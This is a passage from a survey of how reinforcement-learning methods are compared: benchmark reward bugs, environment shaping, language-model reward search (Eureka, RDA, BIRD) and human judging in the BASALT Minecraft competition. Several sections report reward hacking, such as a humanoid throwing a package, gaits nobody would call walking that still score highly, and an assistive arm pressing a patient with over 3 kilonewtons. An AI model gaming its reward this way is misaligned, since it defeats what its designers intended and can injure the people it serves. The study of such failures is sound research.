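In Meta-World the reward differed between papers, but it can also differ between methods in a single experiment. Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, audited their own benchmark, in which five agents assign electric vehicles to charging stations in simulated traffic in Rabat and Tangier. They found five defects, none of which crashed the simulation or made the results look implausible.

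One defect gave the agents different rewards. At the end of a charging session, the reward was meant to include a term of at most 1 for the length of the detour to the charging station. For the two agents that use neural networks, the program scaled the distance to between 0 and 1 before the reward function divided it by 10,000, so the term never exceeded 0.0001. A third agent, which uses a table, received the distance in metres, so its reward included the full term.

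Another defect was that the program counted and penalised a rejection for every second a vehicle waited without getting a place, instead of once per vehicle. In one setting it recorded an average of 9,402 rejections among 75 vehicles, at least 125 times the correct number. In Tangier, the count was inflated by about 9 to 12 times on average.

The third problem was that station breakdowns and the agents' random choices drew on the same random number generator, which undermined the pairing of seeds. One of the learning agents used up to 64 random numbers per learning step while an agent that acts at random used one, so under the same seed they soon faced different breakdowns. The fourth was that a limit on the reward that belonged to a corrected version also applied to the uncorrected version in the same comparison. The fifth was that the documentation listed 17 inputs to the networks but the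 program supplied 13. Networks trained with and without the missing four chose different actions in about 16 per cent of the situations in a fixed test set.

It is harder to say whether any of this changed a conclusion. Moumni and colleagues reran an earlier comparison of two reward versions with shared and with separate random number generators, using 56 training runs in all. They detected no change in the result, but no change, however large, could have reached significance. With seven seeds, the test they used cannot give a p-value below 0.016, and correcting for eight comparisons lowered the threshold to about 0.006. The smallest uncorrected p-value was 0.22, which gives no hint of an effect, but the experiment could easily have missed one.

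They offer a checklist of eight tests that require no new training campaign. For example, two agents with the same seed must encounter identical events in the environment, and one rejected vehicle must add exactly one to the counter. When they later rebuilt the benchmark, the checklist caught two new defects but did not cover three others.

### Rankings that depend on the environment

A ranking of methods may hold for only one version of a task, even when the reward is correct and the same for every method. For example, two widely used benchmarks include Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. The OpenAI Gym version rewards staying upright and moving fast, subtracts a small penalty for effort, and ends the attempt when the robot falls. In the DeepMind Control version, the reward stays between 0 and 1 per step, the attempt continues after a fall, and the robot has an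 extra joint.

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, trained three algorithms on both the Gym and DeepMind versions of the Hopper environment, with 30 seeds each. Two of them, MBPO and ALM, learn to predict the environment, while soft actor-critic does not. On the Gym version, the two predictive methods matched or outperformed soft actor-critic. On the DeepMind version, they earned no reward, while soft actor-critic earned some. With 30 seeds, either result alone would have seemed reliable.

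The reward may not be the main cause, since the robot and the rule for ending an attempt also differ. When Voelcker and colleagues let attempts in the Gym version continue after a fall, MBPO did worse and the other two algorithms hardly changed. They also tried DIAYN, which learns distinguishable behaviours without any reward. DIAYN had found various ways of moving in the original experiments on the Gym version, but on the DeepMind version it learned to fall into different static poses.

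Castro found a similar problem with Atari. He compared DQN, the first deep learning system to play many of these games well, with its successor Rainbow, and their ranking changed dramatically depending on which subset of the games he used. This happened even though he followed a careful protocol, using the interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals throughout.

The Atari reward is also less fixed than Castro's argument for it suggests. Researchers usually clip every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings work across games. Most agents therefore train on a reward that doesn't distinguish 1 point from 1,000, instead of the game's own score. Software libraries differ on whether an attempt ends when the player loses one life, and Castro shows that this choice can greatly affect scores. As a result, two papers can report Atari results for agents trained on different problems.

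Unequal tuning can decide a comparison too. The paper that introduced SimPLe reported that it beat Rainbow when training was short. Hado van Hasselt and colleagues then tuned Rainbow properly for short training, and it beat SimPLe by a wide margin. Castro recommends tuning on one set of games, testing on another, and analysing each game separately instead of relying on an overall average.

### Environments with a known best policy

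On most benchmarks nobody knows the best possible return, so scores show which method did better but not whether any of them did well. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, avoid this problem by choosing the reward and the best achievable return first, then deriving an environment in which that return is the best.

A one-dimensional example illustrates the method. Let the state s be the distance from a target, let a be the action, and let the cost of each step be s² + a², so that the reward is minus the cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, suppose the designer wants the lowest achievable total cost from s to be 2s². If the next state is f(s) + a, the equations give f(s) = 1.247s as the movement without control and a = −0.802s as the best action, so the next state is 0.445s. The cost of the current step is s² for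 the distance plus 0.643s² for the action, and the discounted cost of all later steps is 0.9 × 2 × (0.445s)², or about 0.357s², which makes 2s² in total. Random noise adds only a constant to this total.

Ibrahim and colleagues built simulated jointed arms and vehicles this way. They measured each policy by its *optimality gap*, which is its return minus the best possible return, divided by the size of the best possible return. A perfect policy scores 0. These are three of their five algorithms on the arm:

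| Algorithm | Gap, varied starting positions | Gap, same start every time |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −58.5 | −1,530 |
| Soft actor-critic | −165 | −1,510 |
| PPO | −332 | −64.6 |

PPO does far better than the other two algorithms when every attempt starts from the same position. With varied starts, it has the worst average of the three, but the confidence intervals overlap. An ordinary benchmark would also have ranked TD3 first in the first column, but it would not have shown that TD3's shortfall was nearly 60 times the size of the best possible return. All of these policies control the arm poorly.

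The method works only for costs and dynamics of a particular mathematical form, with simple random noise. Nobody can start from the best policy and construct a realistic environment around it, such as a hospital ward or a busy street. Environments built this way are useful for finding an algorithm's weaknesses, but a good result on them is weak evidence of how the algorithm will perform on tasks whose reward is hard to write.

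### One reward for twenty tasks

Meta-World needed 50 hand-written rewards, any of which could contain an error. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman et al., 2022) uses a single reward for 20 tasks in a three-dimensional survival game. The reward at each step is the change in the agent's energy, which rises when the agent eats and drops when a predator attacks it or it falls too far. Only the world differs between tasks. To test climbing, the program puts food where the agent can reach it only by climbing, and to test bridge-building, it puts a chasm between the agent and the food.

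Nobody has to decide how much reward a step of climbing should earn, which removes one source of arbitrary choices. But the agent gains energy only by eating, so the reward is sparse in practice. In worlds of random difficulty, an algorithm called IMPALA scored 0.000 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the human average. Albrecht and colleagues then added a *curriculum*, which makes a task harder after each success and easier after each failure. With the curriculum, IMPALA scored 0.203, DreamerV2 0.199 and PPO 0.165. This largely moves the design work from the reward to the curriculum, which may suit some algorithms better than others.

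Agents can also satisfy a simple reward in unplanned ways. Some opened doors by jumping while they held the latch, instead of lifting it. This hardly matters in a survival game, but if a household robot opened doors this way, its designers would soon have to change the reward.

### The algorithm a reward was tuned for

The main objection to fixing the reward is that it may favour the algorithm used to tune it, as with the hand-tuned driving rewards. Meta-World's new rewards were clearly tuned to PPO. Their designers wanted it to reach a high success rate on each task within 20 million steps. If it fell short, they could add terms to the reward until it succeeded, and they multiplied the rewards by 10 because this seemed to help. PPO eventually reached a success rate of about 90 per cent on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. The benchmark cannot test whether another algorithm would have done better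 with a different reward, but later experiments with rewards tuned to one algorithm address this question directly.

A fixed reward's bias is public and the same in every paper, which makes results repeatable but not fair. Running more seeds only measures the biased result more precisely. An engineer with a new robot can change the reward, so she needs to know how well each algorithm performs with the best reward she can find for it in the time she has.

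## Counting the reward as part of the method

The second way to compare methods is to give each one a description of the task, let it find its own reward, and then score all the policies on the same task metric. Researchers who favour this approach think designing the reward is most of the work, so a comparison should include it.

### Benchmarks arrive already shaped

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) make a broader version of this argument in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*. They observe that roboticists mostly leave the learning algorithm alone and adjust the environment until the algorithm succeeds. The paper calls this *environment shaping*. Besides the reward, it includes what the policy observes, how its outputs become motor commands, where attempts start, which goals the policy practises on and when a failing attempt ends early. Benchmark users don't see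 this work because the developers did it before releasing the benchmark.

Park and colleagues tested how much shaping the environment matters by removing one adjustment at a time for three simulated robots from a collection called IsaacGymEnvs. They scored every policy in the same unshaped environment. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Adjustment removed | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
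|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Shaped actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Selected observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early ending of failed attempts | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | – | −2,516 |

The robot hand learns nothing from a sparse reward, so its benchmark score owes a great deal to whoever wrote the dense one. For the humanoid, though, the reward is one of the less important adjustments. Removing it costs about 30 per cent of the score, while giving the policy the simulator's raw state instead of selected observations costs all of it. Counting only the reward as part of the method would still leave much of the engineering outside the comparison. (The hand did better without varied goals, probably because the unshaped environment has only one goal.)

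Park and colleagues' remedy is to use three separate environments. The *reference environment* is a plain model of the task, such as a few dishwashers loaded in different ways. A person or a program modifies it to make a *shaped environment* for training. Researchers then score the policy in a *test environment*, which has different dishwashers and no shaping. If the shaping accidentally changed the task, the policy will score poorly in the test. Park and colleagues have also released EnvCoderBench, a set of unshaped environments, so that researchers can include shaping in their comparisons.

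### How a program designs a reward

People have long designed rewards by trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they worked this way, and 89 per cent said that their rewards were not the best possible. Eureka gives the job to a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of an actual Eureka run on Meta-World's button-press task, which went as follows:

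1. *Propose.* The language model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, without the reference reward. It writes eight reward functions as short Python programs.
2. *Screen.* A script checks that each program runs and returns usable numbers. All eight passed.
3. *Train.* PPO trains a policy on each reward for 1 million steps.
4. *Evaluate.* The system measures how often each policy presses the button. The best reward led to 89 per cent success and the worst to 0 per cent.
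5. *Select.* Eureka keeps the best reward and drops the other seven.
6. *Revise.* The language model sees how the terms of the winning reward, such as those for reaching and pressing, changed during training. It then writes new versions of that reward, and the next round begins.

The same language model wrote all eight rewards, and PPO trained on each for the same time. A researcher who had asked for only one reward could have concluded that PPO presses the button nearly every time, or that it never does. Some of the difference in results may be due to chance, since each reward got only one training run.

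When Ma and colleagues limited the feedback to the language model in the last step to success scores, leaving out the individual reward terms, Eureka's average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. A success rate of zero doesn't show whether the arm never reached the button or reached it but failed to push it.

Eureka worked much less well when Park and colleagues asked it to design more than the reward. On the four-legged robot, the human design scored 0.973. Eureka scored 0.986 when it designed only the reward, and about as well when it designed only the observations or only the actions. When it designed the reward and the observations together, the score fell to 0.196, and when it had to design the actions as well, the language model produced no working code. Park and colleagues used GPT-4, which is now an old model. More recently, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra built a search that designs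 observations and rewards together, given only a measure of success, and found that designing the two jointly often helps (*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Whether the search sees the task metric

Eureka ranks its candidate rewards by the task metric. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls such methods *supervised*, and those that have no access to the metric during the search *unsupervised*. A supervised method needs someone to write a good metric first. It also has an advantage in the final comparison, because it chose its reward using the same metric that is used to score it.

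A plain success rate can also mislead the search for a good reward. In one task from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid must walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. Eureka found a reward that led the humanoid to throw the package instead. Throwing counted as success, so the success rate did not show that the reward needed revising.

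Their method, RDA, uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to split the instruction into subtasks. After each round of training, the model scores each subtask between 0 and 1 from video of the policies and explains the score in words. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise it. In one round, the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso, and the model gave the subtask of placing both hands on the package a score of 0.5. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact of whichever hand was touching it less, so pushing with only the torso or one hand earned nothing from that term.

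Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka using the same language model and compute. They measured success with each benchmark's own test. They used GPT-4.1 to rate *alignment*, meaning how closely the behaviour followed the instruction.

| Tasks | Method | Success | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | RDA | 0.42 | 0.70 |
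| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 0.52 | 0.47 |

On the humanoid tasks, each method leads on the kind of measure that guided its search. Eureka selected rewards by success and has the higher success rate, while RDA selected them by a vision-language model's ratings and has the higher alignment rating from another such model. RDA's search used GPT-5, and the evaluator is a different model from the same company, which may make some of the same mistakes. Part of RDA's lead in alignment could therefore come from optimizing for this kind of model's ratings. The package example shows that at least some of the lead is real. RDA's policy succeeded every time after the second round, and its alignment kept rising after that to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

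### Counting the search

The *policy-training budget* is all the training a method uses, including the training that tests candidate rewards. A search with five rounds of ten candidates, each trained for 1 million steps, uses

5 × 10 × 1 million = 50 million steps

A paper that described only the final policy would report 1 million training steps, which would make the method look better than it is. Suppose each reward the language model writes has a 5 per cent chance of producing a policy that works, and ignore any benefit from revision. The chance that at least one of n candidates works is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5 per cent for one candidate, 40 per cent for ten and 92 per cent for 50. Two teams with the same language model and algorithm would report very different results if one tried ten rewards and the other tried 50.

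RDA shows such an effect. On two difficult tasks, its average success rate was 0.20 with one candidate per round, 0.51 with two, 0.90 with four and 1.00 with eight. The difference between one candidate and eight is far larger than the gap between RDA and Eureka in the table above.

The baseline in these comparisons is usually the reference reward, which gets no search. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards beat the human ones on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. They ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, so they tried 400 rewards for each human one. The human rewards also came from trial and error, but nobody recorded how long it took. The benchmark's developers had tuned PPO's settings for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. The result is good evidence that a language model can find better rewards than the ones that ship with a benchmark,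 but it doesn't show whether the language model or an engineer makes better use of a given amount of training.

Recent papers are still inconsistent in how they count the work of finding a reward. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search that stores every reward it has tried, with a video model's comments on the resulting behaviour, and can return to an earlier one. The paper gives each candidate reward the same training time but mostly lets the number of candidates follow each method's usual practice. It also plots results against computing time for two tasks. On those tasks, ROOT used less time than Eureka, and another method, CARD, used much less than ROOT but followed the instructions less well.

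Their error bars also leave out the variation between searches. On a task where a four-legged robot must trot, ROOT scored 86.8 ± 0.3 and Eureka 79.6 ± 0.7, but these ranges come from testing one selected policy per method with three random seeds. They measure how consistently those two policies perform, not whether a second ROOT search would beat a second Eureka search. An engineer choosing between the methods would want to know that, and finding out requires repeating the whole search several times.

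A method can also do better by dividing the same training budget more effectively among candidate rewards. In *ORSO* (2024), Zhang, Hong and colleagues divide training into slices of one hundredth of a full run. After each slice, the program checks the task metric and decides which candidate to train next, so a poor reward uses a few slices instead of a full run. With a budget of 15 full runs, this approach scored 56 per cent higher than training every candidate to the end. The risk is dropping a good reward because its progress is slow at first. Selection rules that committed early to the leading candidate did worse on average than rules that kept checking the others.

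### BIRD: six methods with the same budget

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark built to remove these inequalities. Its developers noticed that nearly all published methods follow the loop described above and differ only in their choices at each step. BIRD therefore represents each method as a short file of settings, such as the number of candidates and the rule for selecting among them. Methods that make the same choice run the same code, which prevents accidental differences like those Moumni and colleagues found in their charging simulation. BIRD covers 14 published methods, though some of their original code is unavailable and some of the language models they used have been withdrawn.

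The developers compared six of the methods. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, wrote all the rewards. Every method except CARD tested 40 candidates per search, in five rounds of eight.

| Method | How it searches | Rewards per search, as published | Policies trained per search in BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best reward of the last round | 80 | 40 |
| REvolve | Breeds rewards in several separate populations | 112 | 40 |
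| RF-Agent | Explores a tree of revisions and can go back to earlier ones | 88 | 40 |
| R* | Swaps terms between rewards and refits their weights | 80 | 40 |
| CARD | Revises one reward at a time and screens it on earlier attempts | 3 | 4 |
| RDA | Revises the reward whose policy looks best on video | 20 | 40 |

Equal budgets are fairer, but they change the methods. RDA got twice as many candidates as in its original tabletop experiments, and REvolve got about a third of its usual number. REvolve normally relies on people's preferences between videos, which BIRD replaced with an automatic score.

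The comparison covered 21 tasks in four suites: ten from Meta-World, five standard locomotion and control tasks, four in which a robot assists a patient, and two from HumanoidBench. Each method repeated its search with ten seeds per task in the first two suites and five per task in the other two. CARD ran only on the first two suites.

REvolve did best in every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. None of the remaining methods consistently beat another by more than the margin of error. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than one might expect given that it used about a tenth of the training steps. Much of the variety among methods in this field therefore seems to make little difference to performance when they share a language model, a learning algorithm and a budget.

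Differences between rewards are easier to see with some learning algorithms than with others. For Meta-World, BIRD uses PPO with its default settings because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks with almost any reasonable reward. An engineer with such a learner may gain little from a better reward search on tasks like these.

### Which parts of the loop help

BIRD's developers next tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA or CARD, wherever it applied. They used nine tasks with five seeds each. Only four choices clearly helped:

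- judging a reward by the policy that earned the most of that reward at any point in training, instead of by the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking candidates by task success
- keeping the last four exchanges of the search in the language model's prompt

If all 30 choices were useless, we would expect about 0.75 of them to look helpful by chance, so most of the four that looked helpful probably are. The benefit of ranking by task success is unsurprising, since the benchmark measures task success. The experiment gives no reason to adopt the other 26 choices, but they may still help, because five seeds could easily miss a modest benefit.

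The evidence that revising rewards helps is mixed. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates beat a single round of 32, and called the evolutionary search indispensable. BIRD's developers divided 16 candidates in different ways, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. On seven of ten Meta-World tasks, how they were divided made no visible difference. On three of the harder ones a single round did worst, and on a fourth it seemed to do best, though that trend was within the variation between seeds. Feedback apparently helps on some tasks that the first attempts don't solve, but adds little on the others.

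Similar results appear outside reward design. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares elaborate systems for evolving programs with two simple alternatives. One samples many programs independently and keeps the best, and the other samples in batches and includes earlier successes in the prompt. With equal budgets, at least one of the simple alternatives matched or beat the elaborate system in every setting. The simple side had two chances to win each time, but the pattern is still striking. Few papers run this check. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that improve their own code or settings for recommendation and ranking, and none had been compared with a random search on the same budget.

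BIRD's developers then built a method, ERA-U, from simple parts. They started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. ERA-U adds five choices to RDA. The language model describes its plan before writing code, the judge gives finer scores, the judge receives the simulator's state as well as video, and the search keeps its current reward until another beats it. The fifth is the first choice in the list above. ERA-U has no access to the benchmark's task metric. A supervised version, ERA-S, differs only in using that metric to rank candidates.

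ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second under the Bradley–Terry model, which rates each method so that the gap between two ratings predicts how often one method beats the other. On the scale BIRD uses, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time. Each seed of one method is compared with each seed of the other on the same task, and the higher score wins. The ranking can therefore combine tasks with different units, but a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.9.

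ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA. Whether ERA-U beat REvolve is less certain, because the paper ranks ERA-U second overall but also says it ranks above every supervised method except REvolve.

The accounting problem also applies to the development of these recipes. Going by the listed steps and seeds, the 24 configurations took roughly 7 billion training steps in total, while a single search uses 40 million on most tasks. None of the six published methods was similarly tuned for BIRD's conditions. Both recipes kept their rankings when the developers excluded every task used during development, so they are not merely fitted to those tasks. Part of their lead may still come from being tuned with this budget and this language model. The developers present the recipes as evidence that simple choices can be effective, and expect further search to beat them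 easily.

### Cost, the language model and the metric

The most obvious objection to this approach is the time it takes. On HumanoidBench, BIRD used about 2,200 hours on high-end graphics processors for 93 searches, or about 24 hours per search. That is practical in a simulator, but usually not on a physical robot, and nobody could run the search in a hospital. Singh, Yang and colleagues needed about 90 minutes of robot time to train one policy to push a mug. Testing 40 rewards at that rate would take 60 hours, and repeating the search with ten seeds would take 600 hours, during which someone would have to be there to put the mug back.

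The result also depends on the language model that writes the rewards. When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, Eureka's scores dropped but still matched or exceeded those of the human-written rewards on most of the nine IsaacGym tasks. BIRD gave every method the same model but did not repeat the comparison with another one. An elaborate search might help a weak model that makes many mistakes but not a strong one, so the ranking of methods could change with each new model release.

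The language model's training data may also have included the reference rewards, in which case leaving them out of the prompt doesn't stop the model from reproducing them. Ma and colleagues could argue that their benchmarks came out at about the time GPT-4's training data ended, or later. That argument doesn't work for a 2026 model, whose training data may include the reference rewards of all four BIRD suites. A new robot has no published reward, so a method that does well on a famous benchmark may do worse on the engineer's actual problem.

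The most serious objection to this approach is that it needs a task metric people trust. Zhang and colleagues call this a key limitation of their method, and give the example of a four-legged robot that should walk with a "nice" gait. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that the metric may not match what people want, or may not exist. A weak metric is more harmful here than in an ordinary comparison because the search also tends to select rewards that exploit the metric's flaws. BIRD's developers watched some of the winning policies and judged that those with high scores on the humanoid tasks moved unnaturally.

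A vision-language model used in place of the metric can also misjudge policies. In *ROOT*, a panel of three such models gave one policy 3.94 out of 5 for trotting, while a measure calculated from the simulator gave it 0 per cent. BIRD's judge was least accurate on the policies that scored highest, where telling good from very good matters most to a search. Some forces or speeds may also be impossible to see on video, however capable the judge is.

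## Letting people judge the behaviour

Searching for a good reward requires a task metric that people trust, and some tasks have none. The third way to compare methods suits these tasks. The researcher describes the task in words, gives the agents no reward, and asks people to watch recorded attempts and decide which agent did better. Supporters of this approach admit that human judges are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. But they argue that a written measure would leave out much of what people want, so an agent could score well without providing it.

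### High scores for strange behaviour

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides the best recent evidence for this view. The paper compares methods that search for rewards, and two of its authors also watched 257 clips of the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated *completion* (how fully the policy achieved the task) and *naturalness* (how closely its behaviour matched what they would expect).

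The clips included 67 policies for a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Nine of these earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters gave the humanoid the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings, and said they were highly confident in every one.

The reference reward for walking combines an upright posture, forward speed and low effort. It does not require the robot to step with alternate legs or face the way it is going. Reinforcement learning often finds odd solutions, but BIRD's developers ruled out training as the cause, because the hand-scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reference reward without any. Behaviour that nobody would call walking or crawling can therefore earn this reward, whichever algorithm is used for training.

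In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy earned at least 75 per cent of the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

The raters gave 75 clips a high rating for completion, and they rated only 11 of those low for naturalness. A success rate may be all a researcher needs for pressing a button or closing a drawer.

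### BASALT: four tasks described in words

The most thorough trial of human judging is BASALT, a competition held in 2021 and 2022 in the video game Minecraft, where players explore a landscape and build things out of blocks. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, argued that agents can infer the goal of ordinary benchmarks from the environment itself. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so agents driven only by curiosity reach high scores without seeing the score. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, a learner that received the same reward at every step still got about a third of an expert's return, because staying upright is much of the task. Minecraft players pursue many different goals, so an agent can infer little from the game about which one its designer intends.

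The organisers set four tasks and provided recordings of people doing them.

| Task | Instructions in brief | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and stop inside it | 3 minutes |
| Waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| Animal pen | Build a pen beside a village house with at least two animals of one kind in it, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
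| House | Build a house in the style of the village, without harming the village, and show it from all sides | 12 minutes |

Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view when it ended the attempt counted as its picture. Teams could use almost any method except extracting extra information from the game's internal state, because a robot in the real world has no equivalent source.

The organisers recorded every agent in the same set of game worlds. A judge read the task description, watched videos of two agents starting from the same point, and said which had done better or called a draw. In 2022 judges also had to justify their choice in writing and answer narrower questions, such as which player chose a better location for the waterfall.

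### How one comparison changes two ratings

BASALT turned these choices into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that Ralf Herbrich and colleagues published in 2006. TrueSkill describes each agent's skill with a mean μ, which is the current best guess, and a standard deviation σ, which is the uncertainty about it. An agent also does better on some attempts than on others, and a constant β sets the size of that variation. If we leave out draws, a win for agent A over agent B changes the means as follows:

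new μ(A) = μ(A) + v × σ(A)² ÷ c

new μ(B) = μ(B) − v × σ(B)² ÷ c

Here c² = 2β² + σ(A)² + σ(B)². The factor v = φ(t) ÷ Φ(t) measures how surprising the result was, where t = (μ(A) − μ(B)) ÷ c, φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t. When the two means are equal, v is about 0.80. It falls towards zero if A was the clear favourite and rises if A was the underdog.

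Suppose both agents are new and have the usual starting values, μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, with β = 4.17. Then c is 13.18, and each mean moves by 0.80 × 69.4 ÷ 13.18, or about 4.2. Agent A's rating rises to 29.2 and agent B's falls to 20.8. A similar formula reduces both standard deviations to 7.2, because the comparison gives some information about each agent.

If B had already been compared many times and had a σ of 1, the same win would raise A by 5.4 and lower B by only 0.08. In the Elo system used for chess, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses. In *BEDD*, which presents the data from the 2022 competition, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) prefer TrueSkill to Elo because it adjusts new agents' ratings faster than established ones and reports how uncertain each rating is. The organisers also used that uncertainty to choose which pair of videos to show next.

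To combine the four tasks, the organisers subtracted the task's average rating from each agent's rating and divided by the standard deviation across agents, or by 1 if the standard deviation was below 1. This minimum avoided magnifying tiny differences on tasks where all agents behaved alike. The organisers then averaged each agent's results over the tasks. A final score of 1 therefore means roughly one standard deviation better than the average competitor, and is meaningful only relative to that group.

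### What the ratings show about methods

The 2022 dataset contains 3,049 comparisons, which took 65 paid workers 273 hours. They cover 17 agents: 13 teams' entries, an imitation baseline that copies the recorded players, an agent that acts at random, and two human players, both authors of the dataset. These are some of the scores:

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
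| Better human player | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Other human player | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The ranking is reassuring, with people far ahead of every program and random actions last. The narrower questions also revealed differences that a simple check would miss. GoUp made waterfalls nearly as often as the human players, but the judges thought it chose worse locations and took worse pictures.

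The result is much less informative as a comparison of learning methods. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, explain that GoUp combined learning with scripts. Its developers labelled thousands of images by hand to train networks that recognise caves, animals and flat ground, and they programmed the sequences of actions that build the house's pillars, walls and doors. Without a reward to design, teams could still engineer many other parts of their agents. The judges also rated only one trained agent per team and task, so the scores don't show whether the same method would do as well if the team trained it again. The organisers did retrain the finalists' agents, but only to check that teams had followed the rules.

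The organisers saw the problem and gave separate prizes for research. One went to KAIROS, a team that trained a reward model on people's preferences and came ninth in 2022 with a score of −0.36. KAIROS had won in 2021 with 0.67. The lower score doesn't show that the team got worse, because it used a different method in 2022 and the average was set by a different group, which now apparently included two skilled human players.

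### Minecraft agents since 2022

Minecraft agents have improved since then. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called Mirror on the BASALT tasks. One network, trained on videos of people playing, generates a video of what should happen next. A second network learns by trial and error which keys and mouse movements produce what the video shows, without a reward or any record of what the players pressed. After five hours of play, Mirror had a higher success rate on the cave and waterfall tasks than the other methods compared, including GoUp. But the success rate doesn't measure whether a waterfall is beautiful, so we don't know how Mirror would rate against the human players.

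General-purpose models can play too, though not yet well. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave four of them screenshots and control of the keyboard and mouse. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 30.3 out of 100 on eight survival tasks and 10.8 on 20 player-made maps, and no model earned full marks on any task. Opus 5.5's survival score rose to 81.0 when the game paused while it was thinking and text descriptions and simple commands replaced the screen, keyboard and mouse. It therefore seems to struggle more with seeing, moving and keeping up than with knowing what to do.

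In *LiveCraft*, a program reads the game's state and awards points for specific achievements, such as obtaining an item or reaching a location. *OpenHA* (2025) reports success rates on more than 800 tasks that its developers checked by hand. Measures like these are cheap and repeatable, but they cover only what a program can check. None of these three evaluations had people compare agents on the BASALT tasks, so they don't show whether the large gap between people and programs in 2022 has closed.

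### How far judges agree

A ranking based on human judgement is of little use if another pair of judges would reverse it. In the BIRD study, the two raters' completion ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means they put the clips in the same order and 0 means their orders were unrelated. For naturalness, the correlation was only 0.54. These figures are rough, because the two had only 24 clips in common for completion and 17 for naturalness. Both raters co-wrote the paper, so they knew the tasks well and knew the study's purpose. A larger group of people unconnected to the study might agree more or less than they did.

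Some of the disagreement may come from raters being inconsistent rather than from differences in taste. When raters saw a clip a second time without warning, they repeated their completion score 84 per cent of the time but their naturalness score only 62 per cent of the time. People apparently find it hard to apply a five-point scale of naturalness consistently, which is one reason to ask them to compare two videos instead.

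Agreement also depends on how bad the behaviour is. The raters had no doubts about the flailing humanoids, but they were highly confident in only 60 per cent of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, and in 47 per cent on the tasks where a robot assists a patient. It is easier to reject a grotesque gait than to choose between two passable ways to open a drawer. As agents improve, more comparisons will be between passable behaviours.

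Choosing between two videos can still be difficult. In 2022, BASALT's judges called a draw in 28 per cent of comparisons on the cave task and 44 per cent on the animal pen and house tasks, down from 80 per cent in 2021. The agents had become easier to tell apart, but the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with crowd workers, and Milani and colleagues acknowledge that the change of judges may explain the drop.

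### What video cannot show

The BIRD study also compared people's completion ratings with each benchmark's own score for the same clip.

| Suite | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Standard locomotion and control | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assisting a patient | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

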